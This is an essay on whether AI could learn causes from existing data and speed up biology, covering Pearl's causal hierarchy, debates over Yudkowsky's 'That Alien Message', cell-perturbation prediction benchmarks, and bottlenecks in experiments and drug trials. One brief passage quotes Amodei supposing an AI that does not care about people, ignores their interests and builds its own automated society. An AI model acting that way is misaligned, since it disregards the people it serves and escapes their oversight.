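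Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: seeing (patterns in what happens by itself), doing (the effects of interventions) and imagining (what would have happened if someone had acted differently). *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which states that for almost every possible system, data from one level cannot answer some questions at the next. Between seeing and doing, this holds for every system, because one can always construct another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. More observations or computing power cannot distinguish the two systems.

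Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented drug. If every patient took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Yet in the records, 74% of patients who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. This is because doctors give the drug mostly to people who would probably have lived anyway. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Nearly all of these have high blood pressure, none of the others do, and doctors prescribe the drug mainly for high blood pressure. The drug raises survival from 70% to 100% among resistant patients and cuts it from 30% to zero among the rest.

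The survival figures alone leave a wide range of possible survival rates if everyone took the drug. In the example, 29% of patients took it, and the survivors among them make up 21.5% of all patients. The other 71% never took it, so the records do not show what it would have done to them. Overall survival could be as low as 21.5% if the drug killed all of them, or as high as 92.5% if it saved them all. More records would make these two limits more precise but would not bring them closer together. A trial that assigned the drug by coin toss would show the true figures, 25% and 40%, directly.

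### How background knowledge fills the gap

Bareinboim and colleagues say that the theorem does not make it impossible to learn about causes from observation. It means that observers have to add assumptions. Suppose we know that, apart from chance, the doctors in the example decide by blood pressure alone. Then we can compare treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
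|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Weighting each row by its share of patients gives 25% survival if everyone takes the drug and 40% if nobody does, the same as in the trial. The table also shows a better policy. If doctors gave the drug to everyone with high blood pressure and nobody else, 47% would survive. But these conclusions depend on the assumption. If the doctors had also gone by how ill each patient looked, and nobody had recorded that, the same calculation could give the wrong answer and nothing in the data would show it.

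Knowledge of mechanisms is the strongest kind of background knowledge. An agent that knows all of a system's mechanisms can calculate what any intervention would do, so the theorem does not limit it. For example, we know how a barometer works, so we know that holding its needle still would not prevent a storm. This is the best argument that physics could replace experiments. For a cell or an economy, however, the agent would have to know how the parts are arranged and be able to carry out the calculation.

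Existing data sometimes contain a natural experiment. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so drug companies tried to raise it. In 2006 Pfizer stopped a trial of one such drug, torcetrapib, in about 15,000 patients because more of those taking it were dying. Six years later Benjamin Voight, Sekar Kathiresan and colleagues studied people who had inherited a gene variant that raises HDL. Because gene variants are inherited largely at random, these people should otherwise have resembled everyone else, yet they had no fewer heart attacks. With enough genetic data, a good analyst could have doubted the drug before any trial. But studying the variant would not have revealed that torcetrapib also raises blood pressure, a side effect specific to that molecule.

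*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proves a related limit. Under its assumptions, several common training methods cannot teach a language model to distinguish causal hypotheses that lead to similar observations. As a remedy, it proposes asking the model simple questions about what changes under an intervention and combining the answers in a separate program. This can work only if the model has already learned something about interventions. It may well have, because its training text includes reports of many experiments. A superintelligence that had read the scientific literature would likewise have experimental results to draw on, not only observations.

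### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim about data in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple. The story is set on an Earth where people as gifted as Einstein are a thousand times more common than on ours. The stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. After seven weeks people have a grid of about four million bits, and ten years later another grid begins to arrive. From a handful of these grids they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe, and they eventually outwit the senders, who think far more slowly. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently.

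His standard of efficiency is *Solomonoff induction*, in which an ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The reasoner halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in its program, then updates on the data. Nobody could run this procedure exactly, but it gives an idea of what is possible in principle. If the laws of physics fit into a kilobyte, about 8,000 bits of perfectly informative data could single them out, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits.

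titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 that the bits in those frames are about the wrong things. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them by less than a thousandth of an atom's width during three webcam frames. The downward fall fits Newton's theory, but it also fits a camera in an accelerating spaceship, or a rule that things simply go down. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. titotal then reveals that the apple and the grass in the essay's own illustrations are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory of gravity.

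Bayes' rule makes the disagreement clearer. For two theories A and B,

odds of A over B after the data = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

If both theories make the data equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Three frames of an apple give a fraction extremely close to 1 when general relativity is compared with Newton's theory. Yudkowsky accepts the principle, since he writes in the same story that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He claims only that general relativity would be under consideration, not that it would be the favourite. But Solomonoff's ideal reasoner considers every computable law before seeing the first frame, so Yudkowsky's claim implies very little about what can be learned from the frames.

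When the data don't distinguish between the theories, their ranking depends on which is simpler, a question that readers of titotal's essay debated. One argued that general relativity might seem as simple as Newton's theory to a mind used to curved geometry, and that people confuse a law that is simple to state with one that is easy to compute. titotal answered that general relativity looks natural only to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the speed of light, as Einstein did. Another reader doubted that a purely Newtonian world could contain apples, since real matter depends on quantum physics, an argument that assumes the pictures show real matter.

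Another reply was that a hypothesis that predicts pixels must describe a camera, a planet and apples as well as a law of gravity, and that this extra description is far longer than the law. A reasoner that penalises length might therefore choose a worse law that needs less extra description. Someone else thought a megabyte might cover everything, in which case a somewhat longer video could be enough. Nobody in the discussion had a way to calculate this.

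The laws of physics are the easiest thing to infer from existing data, because they are short and their effects appear everywhere. By contrast, the sequence of a dog's genome has almost no correlation with unrelated data such as a film of an apple.

### Einstein, Vulcan and the particle accelerators

Yudkowsky and Soares give a better example in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They argue that Einstein reached general relativity from very little data, and that careful thinkers could tell he was right before 1919, when astronomers photographed an eclipse to measure how much the sun bends starlight. His theory already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. The drift is 43 arcseconds per century, about a hundredth of a degree, and Einstein's equations gave that figure with no adjustable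 numbers.

Einstein achieved a great deal here by reasoning, but the data he relied on took a long time to collect. Urbain Le Verrier discovered the drift in 1859, using timings of Mercury's passages across the sun that went back to 1697. Einstein also drew on decades of experiments on light and electricity. In 1911 he predicted only half the correct bending of starlight, but he found the mistake himself by 1915, before anyone had measured the bending.

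Le Verrier's career shows how unreliable such inferences can be. In 1846 he attributed oddities in the orbit of Uranus to an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of his predicted position. He also attributed Mercury's drift to an unseen planet, called Vulcan, but that planet does not exist.

Amodei uses particle physics as the opposite case in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Physicists have many ingenious theories that go beyond their current one, but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. If two theories differ only at energies that no experiment has reached, the existing data are equally likely under both. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, and thinking more about the data cannot change it. A superintelligence might still show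 that some of the theories contradict themselves, or find a neglected clue in old measurements, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit, though nobody knows whether such a clue exists.

### When can thought replace measurement?

Reasoning can replace a new measurement when existing data already favour one possibility but nobody has worked that out. This was true of Mercury's orbit and of the genetic evidence on HDL. Biology probably has many more such cases, where there are far more published results than any person can read.

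An agent can also skip a measurement when every remaining possibility calls for the same action, or when it can prepare for all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. Preparing for every possibility is practical when there are only two, but not when there are 2¹²⁸, as with the passwords the coin tosses could produce.

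When the possibilities fit the existing data equally well but call for different actions, the agent has to measure something or guess. Greater intelligence helps it choose what to measure. Suppose one of 1,000 genes causes a disease, and each is equally likely to be the cause. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If the agent can design tests that each rule out half of the remaining genes, it needs about ten. With yes-or-no tests, no agent can average fewer than that, however long it thinks.

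## How well can living cells be predicted and altered today?

Biologists can now turn genes up or down in hundreds of thousands of living cells, changes they call *perturbations*, and then count the RNA messages in each cell. They can use the results to test directly whether a computer can predict how a cell responds to a perturbation. Many recent attempts at prediction use *foundation models*, large neural networks that learn general patterns from the RNA counts of millions of cells, much as language models learn from text. Their developers hope to use them to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done.

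### Deep learning against simple arithmetic

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compares five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with very simple rules. The first test used data from human leukaemia cells in which another group had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. One simple rule always predicts no change. Another, the additive rule, adds the two genes' separate effects. If gene A raises the level of an RNA message by 3 units on a logarithmic scale and gene B lowers it by 1, the rule predicts a rise of 2.

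All seven models made substantially larger errors than the additive rule. That rule cannot predict interactions, where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, so a good model could have outperformed the additive rule. But none of the seven identified interactions more reliably than the rule that predicts no change.

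The second test covered genes that were not altered in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat a baseline that predicted the same result for every gene, the average effect of the alterations in the training data. The best predictions came from a simple linear model first trained on experiments that altered genes in a different type of cell. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This fits Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing, since those collections contain no interventions.

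### The dispute over scoring

Part of the problem may lie in how researchers measure error. Suppose a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 20. A model that correctly identifies all 20 genes but is off by 0.2 units on every gene has a total squared error of 40, so it scores worse than predicting no change, even though that prediction is useless to a biologist.

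Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, made this kind of objection to the earlier comparisons. They tested how well 13 measures could distinguish predictions known to be good from ones known to be uninformative, using 14 datasets. Several common measures distinguished them poorly. On the measures that distinguished them well, deep-learning models beat the average, the no-change rule and linear models, and sometimes the additive rule.

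Other measures make the models look more accurate than they are. In slides for an EMBL (2025) workshop, Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber note that a popular correlation score is too high when perturbed cells differ systematically from untouched ones. For example, if altering almost any gene stresses the cell, a model can score well by predicting stress every time. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as established models across ten datasets.

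*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that how accurate a model appears depends heavily on the measure used. It tested six prediction models and three simple baselines on cells from people who were not in the training data. For all nine, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was above 0.9, but only about 35% of the 50 genes that a model expected to change most were among the 50 that did. For new pairs of genes, this overlap was below 20% for every model, even when the training data included both genes in other experiments. For new drugs, two models predicted the right direction of change for about 81% of the affected genes, but the changes they predicted were less than a third of the real size.

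According to a 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, it is still unsettled whether foundation models beat simple baselines. That seems right for the average case. But for choosing an intervention, the overlap figures are more informative than the correlations, and the overlap is low.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, has run a public contest on this problem since 2025. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the first round, in which over 1,200 teams submitted predictions. The organisers had reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released some of the results and asked teams to predict the rest. They scored each prediction on whether it was closer to the results of the right experiment than to those of the others, whether it identified the right genes, and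 how large its average error was.

Almost every model had a larger average error than the baseline. The contest gave no extra penalty for this, so the leading teams focused on the other two scores. Some found that enlarging all their predicted changes raised the first of these. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that such transformations could make even random data outscore the top models. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) recounts how a statistical model first described in 1970 led the table for a while and finished 15th. The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined deep learning with basic statistics such as how often each gene had changed in earlier experiments. Arc Institute concluded that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines, though they had improved at telling perturbations apart.

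The second round was harder to exploit and closer to what biologists need. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in cell types they had seen only in the undisturbed state. Six measures counted towards the final ranking. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399, followed by two independent researchers with 0.3348 and the drug company Xaira with 0.3263.

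The leading teams all started from measurements of the same perturbations in other cells, then adjusted them for the new cells. Public data already covered at least 277 of the 300 genes. Illumina had its own atlas covering over 200 cell lines, while the two independent researchers cleaned up and combined 222 public datasets. Xaira had trained a foundation model on more than 37 million cells, but also combined the model's output with results from existing experiments.

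Arc's analysis of the practice round found that the models' predictions were too alike across cell types. When the same gene was targeted in different types of cell, the best models' predictions had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the measured effects. The models captured little of how cell types differ beyond what they have in common. They also predicted too many changes. A typical perturbation significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, whereas Illumina's winning model predicted about 500. David Burke, one of Arc's advisers, said the models do not yet add much to what you would learn by looking up the real measurement in another type of cell.

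### A shortage of data or a permanent limit?

So far these failures look more like the result of a shortage of data. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) compared more than 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. They too saw no clear benefit from foundation models on the small set of leukaemia experiments that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used for gene pairs. But on a larger set, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell types, some models were much better than others.

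Repeated experiments never agree exactly, which limits how accurately any method can predict their results. In leukaemia cells, Cole and colleagues' best method closed 77% of the gap between always predicting the average effect and this experimental limit. To predict the effect of altering a new gene, it simply averages the measured effects of altering the most similar genes. The ten best ways of judging similarity all drew on existing knowledge, such as maps of which proteins interact or written descriptions of genes. Valence Labs' *Grounding Perturbation Prediction in Biological Knowledge* reports that TxPert, which also uses such maps, predicts the effects of altering single genes almost as well as repeating the experiment does. Drug effects are harder to predict. No method that Cole and colleagues tried convincingly beat simple controls at predicting how strongly a new drug changes each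 gene's activity, though some were better at predicting which genes would change.

Funders also think data are the bottleneck. According to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026), American agencies, technology companies and Biohub have committed $1.8 billion to producing and sharing data for such models.

Prediction errors would be evidence of a permanent limit if they stopped falling as perturbation data accumulated, for many kinds of model, and stayed well above the disagreement between repeated experiments. Even then, the data might be leaving out something important, since RNA counts do not show how much of each protein a cell contains or where those proteins are. The strongest evidence would be cells that respond differently to the same perturbation although nobody can find any earlier difference between them.

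There is a little evidence on how long forecasts for single cells stay accurate. In 2009 Sabrina Spencer, Peter Sorger and colleagues gave human cells a signal that triggers cell death and filmed when each one died. Sister cells produced by a recent division died at similar times. The more time had passed since the division, the more their times of death differed, because their protein levels had drifted apart. A forecast for a single cell therefore becomes unreliable within hours or days unless someone measures the cell again. The proportion of cells that die can still be predictable, and for most treatments that is what a doctor needs to know.

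### Why proteins were easier

AlphaFold succeeded in predicting protein structures years before anything comparable existed for cells, partly because a protein's structure is a better-defined target. Most proteins fold into one main shape, which laboratories can measure and compare with the prediction. A cell's response to a perturbation depends on its type, what it was doing beforehand and when the response is measured.

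The data also cover proteins much better. The structures that AlphaFold was trained on include most of the common ways in which proteins fold, but 20,000 human genes make about 200 million pairs, and each pair may behave differently in each of hundreds of cell types. Surviving protein sequences also show which changes a protein tolerates, because organisms with a broken version of an essential protein mostly died out. There is no such evolutionary record of what happens when a biologist turns down a gene in a cultured leukaemia cell.

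Protein design has also improved quickly. In 2022 Longxing Cao, David Baker and colleagues designed small proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets. They tested at least 15,000 designs for each target, and fewer than 1% worked. A year later Baker's group tested 95 designs from an AI system, RFdiffusion, against each of five targets, and 19% worked. In 2025 Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues reported an average success rate of 46% for another system, BindCraft, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the target.

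These success rates determine how many designs a team has to make and test. If one design in 1,000 works, the team needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. At 19% it needs 15, and at 46% it needs five. These figures are too optimistic because they assume that designs succeed or fail independently, whereas for some targets every design fails. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo produced proteins that attached to seven of eight targets, but none that attached to the eighth. Attaching to a target is only a first step towards a medicine, which must also reach the right tissue and do no serious harm there.

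Success rates are lower for whole genomes, even very simple ones. In 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used AI to design genomes for a virus with 11 genes that infects only bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked. Such a virus relies on its host for most of what a living thing needs, so this is still far from designing a cell. Even a minimal bacterium, which Hutchison and Venter's team built in 2016, was hard to design. Their first design, based mainly on what biologists already knew about gene functions, did not produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes throughout the genome to see which ones the cell could do without, and succeeded after three rounds of designing, building and testing.

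### Turning cells back without a model

Biologists have also changed cells dramatically without being able to predict what each gene would do. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka turned mature connective-tissue cells from mice into cells very like embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue. They started with 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells. They also gave the mature cells a drug-resistance gene that switched on only if a cell became stem-like. The drug then killed the cells that had not become stem-like, so even rare successes were easy to find.

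No single gene produced stem-like cells, but all 24 together did. There are about 16.8 million possible combinations of 24 genes, far too many to test, so Takahashi and Yamanaka left out one gene at a time. When any one of ten particular genes was missing, no colonies of stem-like cells had appeared after ten days. Those ten together worked better than all 24. They then left out each of the ten in turn and found that four were enough to produce stem-like cells. In all, they tested about 60 combinations.

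This shortcut depended on some luck. If one of the 24 genes had blocked the change, the full set would have failed, leaving no working set from which to remove genes. If two genes could have done the same job, leaving out either would have made no difference, and the procedure would have discarded both. Control was also far from complete, as fewer than one cell in 1,000 changed. When Yamanaka's group bred mice from such cells in 2007, about a fifth of the offspring developed tumours, because one of the four genes, c-Myc, can cause cancer when it becomes active again.

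Vaccination also works without a detailed model, because the body does most of the searching for receptors that fit the vaccine. It makes immune cells with an enormous variety of receptors, largely at random. Cells whose receptors fit the vaccine multiply, some of them mutate, and those that fit best then multiply most. A physician can give the vaccine without knowing which receptors will fit it. Health workers eradicated smallpox by 1980 through vaccination and careful tracking of outbreaks.

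### When living things help the controller, and when they resist

Four genes can be enough to put a cell into a stem-like state because a cell that comes close to one of its stable states settles into it. In 2005 Sui Huang, Donald Ingber and colleagues gave two different chemicals to human leukaemia cells, each of which makes them mature into a kind of white blood cell. The activity of thousands of genes at first changed in quite different ways, but over several days the two groups of cells converged on nearly the same state. There also seems to be more than one way into the stem-like state, since in 2007 James Thomson's group produced it in human cells with four genes, only two of which were among Yamanaka's.

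Organisms also use feedback to hold many quantities steady, such as temperature and blood sugar. A surgeon can therefore make a large cut and leave most of the repair to the patient's body. But a system that corrects disturbances will also correct some that a doctor makes deliberately. The drug vemurafenib, for example, blocks an overactive form of the protein BRAF that makes some cancers grow. Among cancers with this form, it shrinks about half of melanomas but only about one in 20 colon cancers. In 2012 René Bernards and colleagues found that blocking BRAF in colon cancer cells stops the cells from suppressing another protein, EGFR, which starts the growth signals again. Melanoma cells usually have little EGFR. A later treatment that blocks both proteins shrinks about one in five of these colon cancers.

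Redundancy causes similar trouble. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and in good conditions it can survive losing any one of about 5,000 of them, often because other genes can perform the same function. This makes the cell robust, but altering a single gene may have no effect, and single-gene experiments can miss what a gene does.

Evolution can undo an intervention that worked at first. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells and one in ten million resists a drug. About 100 cells survive the treatment and can grow into a new tumour that the drug does not affect. If a second drug works in an unrelated way, and resistance to it is equally rare, only one cell in 10¹⁴ resists both. The chance that the tumour contains even one such cell is about one in 100,000. The calculation fails if a single mutation protects against both drugs, as often happens in real tumours.

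HIV mutates so fast that it soon escaped each of the early drugs, but since 1996 combinations of three drugs have kept it under control in most patients who take them regularly. Doctors cannot predict which copy of the virus will mutate next, but they only need to make it very unlikely that any copy acquires the mutations needed to escape all three. They test patients' blood regularly in case one does.

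## How far can experiments be shortened?

Nobody can yet reliably predict what a new drug or an altered gene will do, so anyone who wants to control a living system has to experiment. An AI might think thousands of times faster than a biologist, but the cells in its dishes would divide at their usual rate. How much it learned in a year would depend on how many experiments it had to do one after another and how long each one took.

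### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful?

Amodei takes his idea of marginal returns to intelligence from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so if it is short of planes, more pilots won't help much. He lists five things that could hold back a very capable AI in the same way:

- *Speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments cannot start until earlier ones have finished.
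- *Need for data.* More thinking does not help when the relevant facts are missing.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems, including chaotic ones, would remain hard to predict.
- *Constraints from humans.* People have laws, habits and interests that a well-behaved AI would respect.
- *Physical laws.* Some limits, such as the speed of light, are absolute.

Amodei expects AI to get around such limits partly by developing tests on cells for questions that researchers now need live animals to answer. He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argues that a few new tools and techniques drive most of this progress, and that scientists could often have found them much earlier. One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial DNA behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they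 could use it to edit genes.

The history of CRISPR only partly supports him, because researchers spent some of that time collecting data. They found the first good clue to what the DNA does in 2005, when they noticed that parts of it matched the genomes of viruses. Other laboratories had to sequence those genomes first. Researchers didn't discover one RNA molecule that the natural system needs until 2011. A better thinker would probably have saved some of the 25 years, but not all of them.

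Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, since experiments take time and researchers usually need several attempts. In a later interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he spoke of diminishing returns to intelligence. He said chess and Go leave room for ability far above a genius's, but the real world has many limits. He questioned whether a godlike machine would do much better at problems in biology than 100 million geniuses. One reader of his essay had objected that nobody can be confident there is no way around most of these limits.

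Amodei also told Douthat that an AI with no need to care about people could perhaps go to Mars and build its own society of automated factories. The maximum speed he has in mind depends partly on how fast people can change their society humanely. An AI that ignored people's interests could exceed that part of the limit, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

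Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement uses a shopping trip to show why faster thinking alone gains less than one might expect. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make it only three times faster.

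In general, if a share *f* of the time goes on tasks that become *s* times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to an imaginary three-year project. The project consists of 24 months of thinking, reading and writing, 9 months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and 3 months of waiting on biological processes that can't be sped up. If the thinking, reading and writing become 100 times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes a little over 12 months. If the laboratory work also becomes 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup, and waiting makes up 83% of that time.

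The three months of waiting are an assumption. The speedups come from published reports, many of which cover single tasks under good conditions. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight biomedical researchers about the speedups, and seven thought they were too high for carrying out experiments. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time.

The calculation also treats the number of experiments as fixed. Suppose a project needs ten three-month experiments on mice, each depending on the one before. It takes two and a half years, however many mice the laboratory has. An AI that chose its experiments well enough to need only three would finish in nine months. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very fast thinkers would work on ways to save time like this. A one-day incubation would feel like 27 years to a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, which is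 plenty of time to look for a better method.

### Six ways around a slow experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to save time on experiments, and medicine has real cases that test each of them.

Existing data sometimes already contain the answer. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI searched a database built from the scientific literature for drugs that might treat COVID-19 and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Trials later confirmed that it reduces deaths. Doctors also had plausible reasons to try the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, and only trials showed that it did not help. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers get space probes right before launch because they can't keep sending new ones. But those engineers have well-tested rules about metals and orbits, and drug designers have nothing as reliable for the human body.

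A faster test can also replace a slow one. In the 1990s, regulators began to judge HIV drugs by the amount of virus in the blood, which changes within weeks, instead of waiting to see which patients developed AIDS. This worked because earlier studies had shown that the amount of virus predicts how patients fare. Other quick measures have misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. In a trial that compared death rates, 63 of 755 patients given either of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo. A new quick test usually has to be checked against the slow outcome at least once, which is a serious problem for research on ageing. Amodei concedes that if a treatment doubled the human lifespan, researchers might not know it within the 5 to 10 years of his forecast.

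Many cheap, unreliable tests can be as good as one reliable test if their errors are independent. If a test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 independent tests is right about 98% of the time. More tests do not help if they are all wrong for the same reason. In 2006, Victoria O'Collins and colleagues counted 1,026 treatments that researchers had tried for acute stroke. Many had protected animals' brains, but almost none helped patients. The animals were mostly young and healthy, unlike most people who have strokes, and more experiments on similar animals would have repeated the mistake.

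An experimenter can also test several things at once and then separate their effects by calculation. In 2023, Douglas Yao, Brian Cleary and colleagues did this with 598 genes in immune cells and cut the cost about tenfold. The calculation gets harder when the altered genes affect each other. In the leukaemia data described earlier, about 4% of possible gene pairs interacted. A cell with ten altered genes has 45 such pairs, so at that rate about two interactions would disturb each measurement.

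The fifth proposal is to build faster equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering a single bacterium that can make every drug an AI wants to try, or one that takes instructions by radio. Biologists have engineered yeast to make the raw material for the malaria drug artemisinin, but doing so took roughly 150 person-years, much of it spent on experiments. They can also make neurons fire by shining light on them. Radio control is more doubtful. Some groups have reported controlling animal cells with radio waves or magnets, but in 2016 the neuroscientist Markus Meister calculated that the proposed effects were at least 100,000 times too weak.

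Finally, one can skip a test and prepare for every likely answer. Identifying the bacteria in a patient's blood can take a day or more, so doctors treat suspected blood poisoning immediately with antibiotics that kill many kinds. This fails when the right treatment for one possibility is dangerous for another. Most strokes come from a clot and some from bleeding, and a drug that dissolves clots can kill a patient who is bleeding, so doctors have to scan the brain first.

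### What the Human Genome Project sped up

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of people noticing bottlenecks and removing them. They write that the project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and that researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with better methods and equipment.

The overall dates and costs are right. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and ended in April 2003, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. But the burst of sequencing came earlier than they say. Laboratories produced most of the draft between March 1999 and June 2000, after automated machines had improved and a private company, Celera, had announced that it would sequence the genome first. Researchers spent the last years filling gaps and correcting errors. About 8% of the genome was still missing in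 2003, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not piece together, and researchers did not complete the sequence until 2022.

DNA sequencing is unusually easy to speed up because laboratories can read huge numbers of fragments in parallel. The Human Genome Project had to grow bacteria to copy the fragments, but little else in it involved waiting for living things. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000, yet trials and review of a drug still typically take about a decade.

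### Why do drug trials take so long?

The American trade group BIO and two data companies calculated how drugs fared between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Average time | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety in small groups | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2: first evidence that the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3: large comparison | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91% |

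About 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market, after an average of 10.5 years. Greater intelligence may reduce the failures more than the delays. If twice as many drugs passed phase 2, and later success rates stayed the same, twice as many would reach the market, though each would take as long as before.

Amodei blames much of the slowness on drugs that barely work, because it takes many patients to detect a small effect. A common rule of thumb is

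patients per group ≈ 16/*d*²,

where *d* is the average effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. If *d* is 0.2, each group needs about 400 patients, but if it is 1, each needs only 16. The leukaemia drug imatinib restored normal blood counts in 53 of the 54 patients who received adequate doses in its first trial. It went from its first patient to American approval in under three years.

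Other delays come from how people organise research. According to Hebenstreit and colleagues, ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. In one study, peer review of a paper took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round on it.

The COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly a trial can go when governments remove many such delays. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines about nine months after the first volunteer received one. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped the phases of their trials. But Pfizer's trial still had to leave three weeks between doses and wait for enough of its about 43,000 volunteers to fall ill. Its main result came from 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group.

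Amodei thinks approval of the COVID-19 vaccines should arguably have taken about two months. That would probably have required deliberately infecting volunteers, and would have left little time to look for side effects. The fast design also depended on earlier, slower work on the related disease MERS, which had taught scientists how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape. They had published the method in 2017.

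Rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, shows how much time AI can save without changing the trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and the drug molecule. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that this took 18 months, compared with the usual five to six years or more. The company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) that after this stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

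The company had chosen the molecule by early 2021. In a 12-week phase 2 trial, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, but that group had only 18 people. The first phase 3 patient received a dose on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

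The phase 3 trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each, because the disease usually progresses slowly. Most of the remaining two or three years will go on recruiting patients, analysing the results and obtaining approval. More hospitals and faster regulators could shorten these steps. If regulators approve the drug in 2029 or 2030, the whole process will have taken 10 to 11 years, compared with about 14 or 15 at the usual pace of discovery, so making discovery more than three times faster will have shortened the total by less than a third.

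### Laboratories run by AI

Laboratory experiments can be sped up more. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. In six rounds over six months, the system tested about 36,000 mixtures. It reduced the cost of one test protein from $698 per gram, for the best published recipe, to $422.

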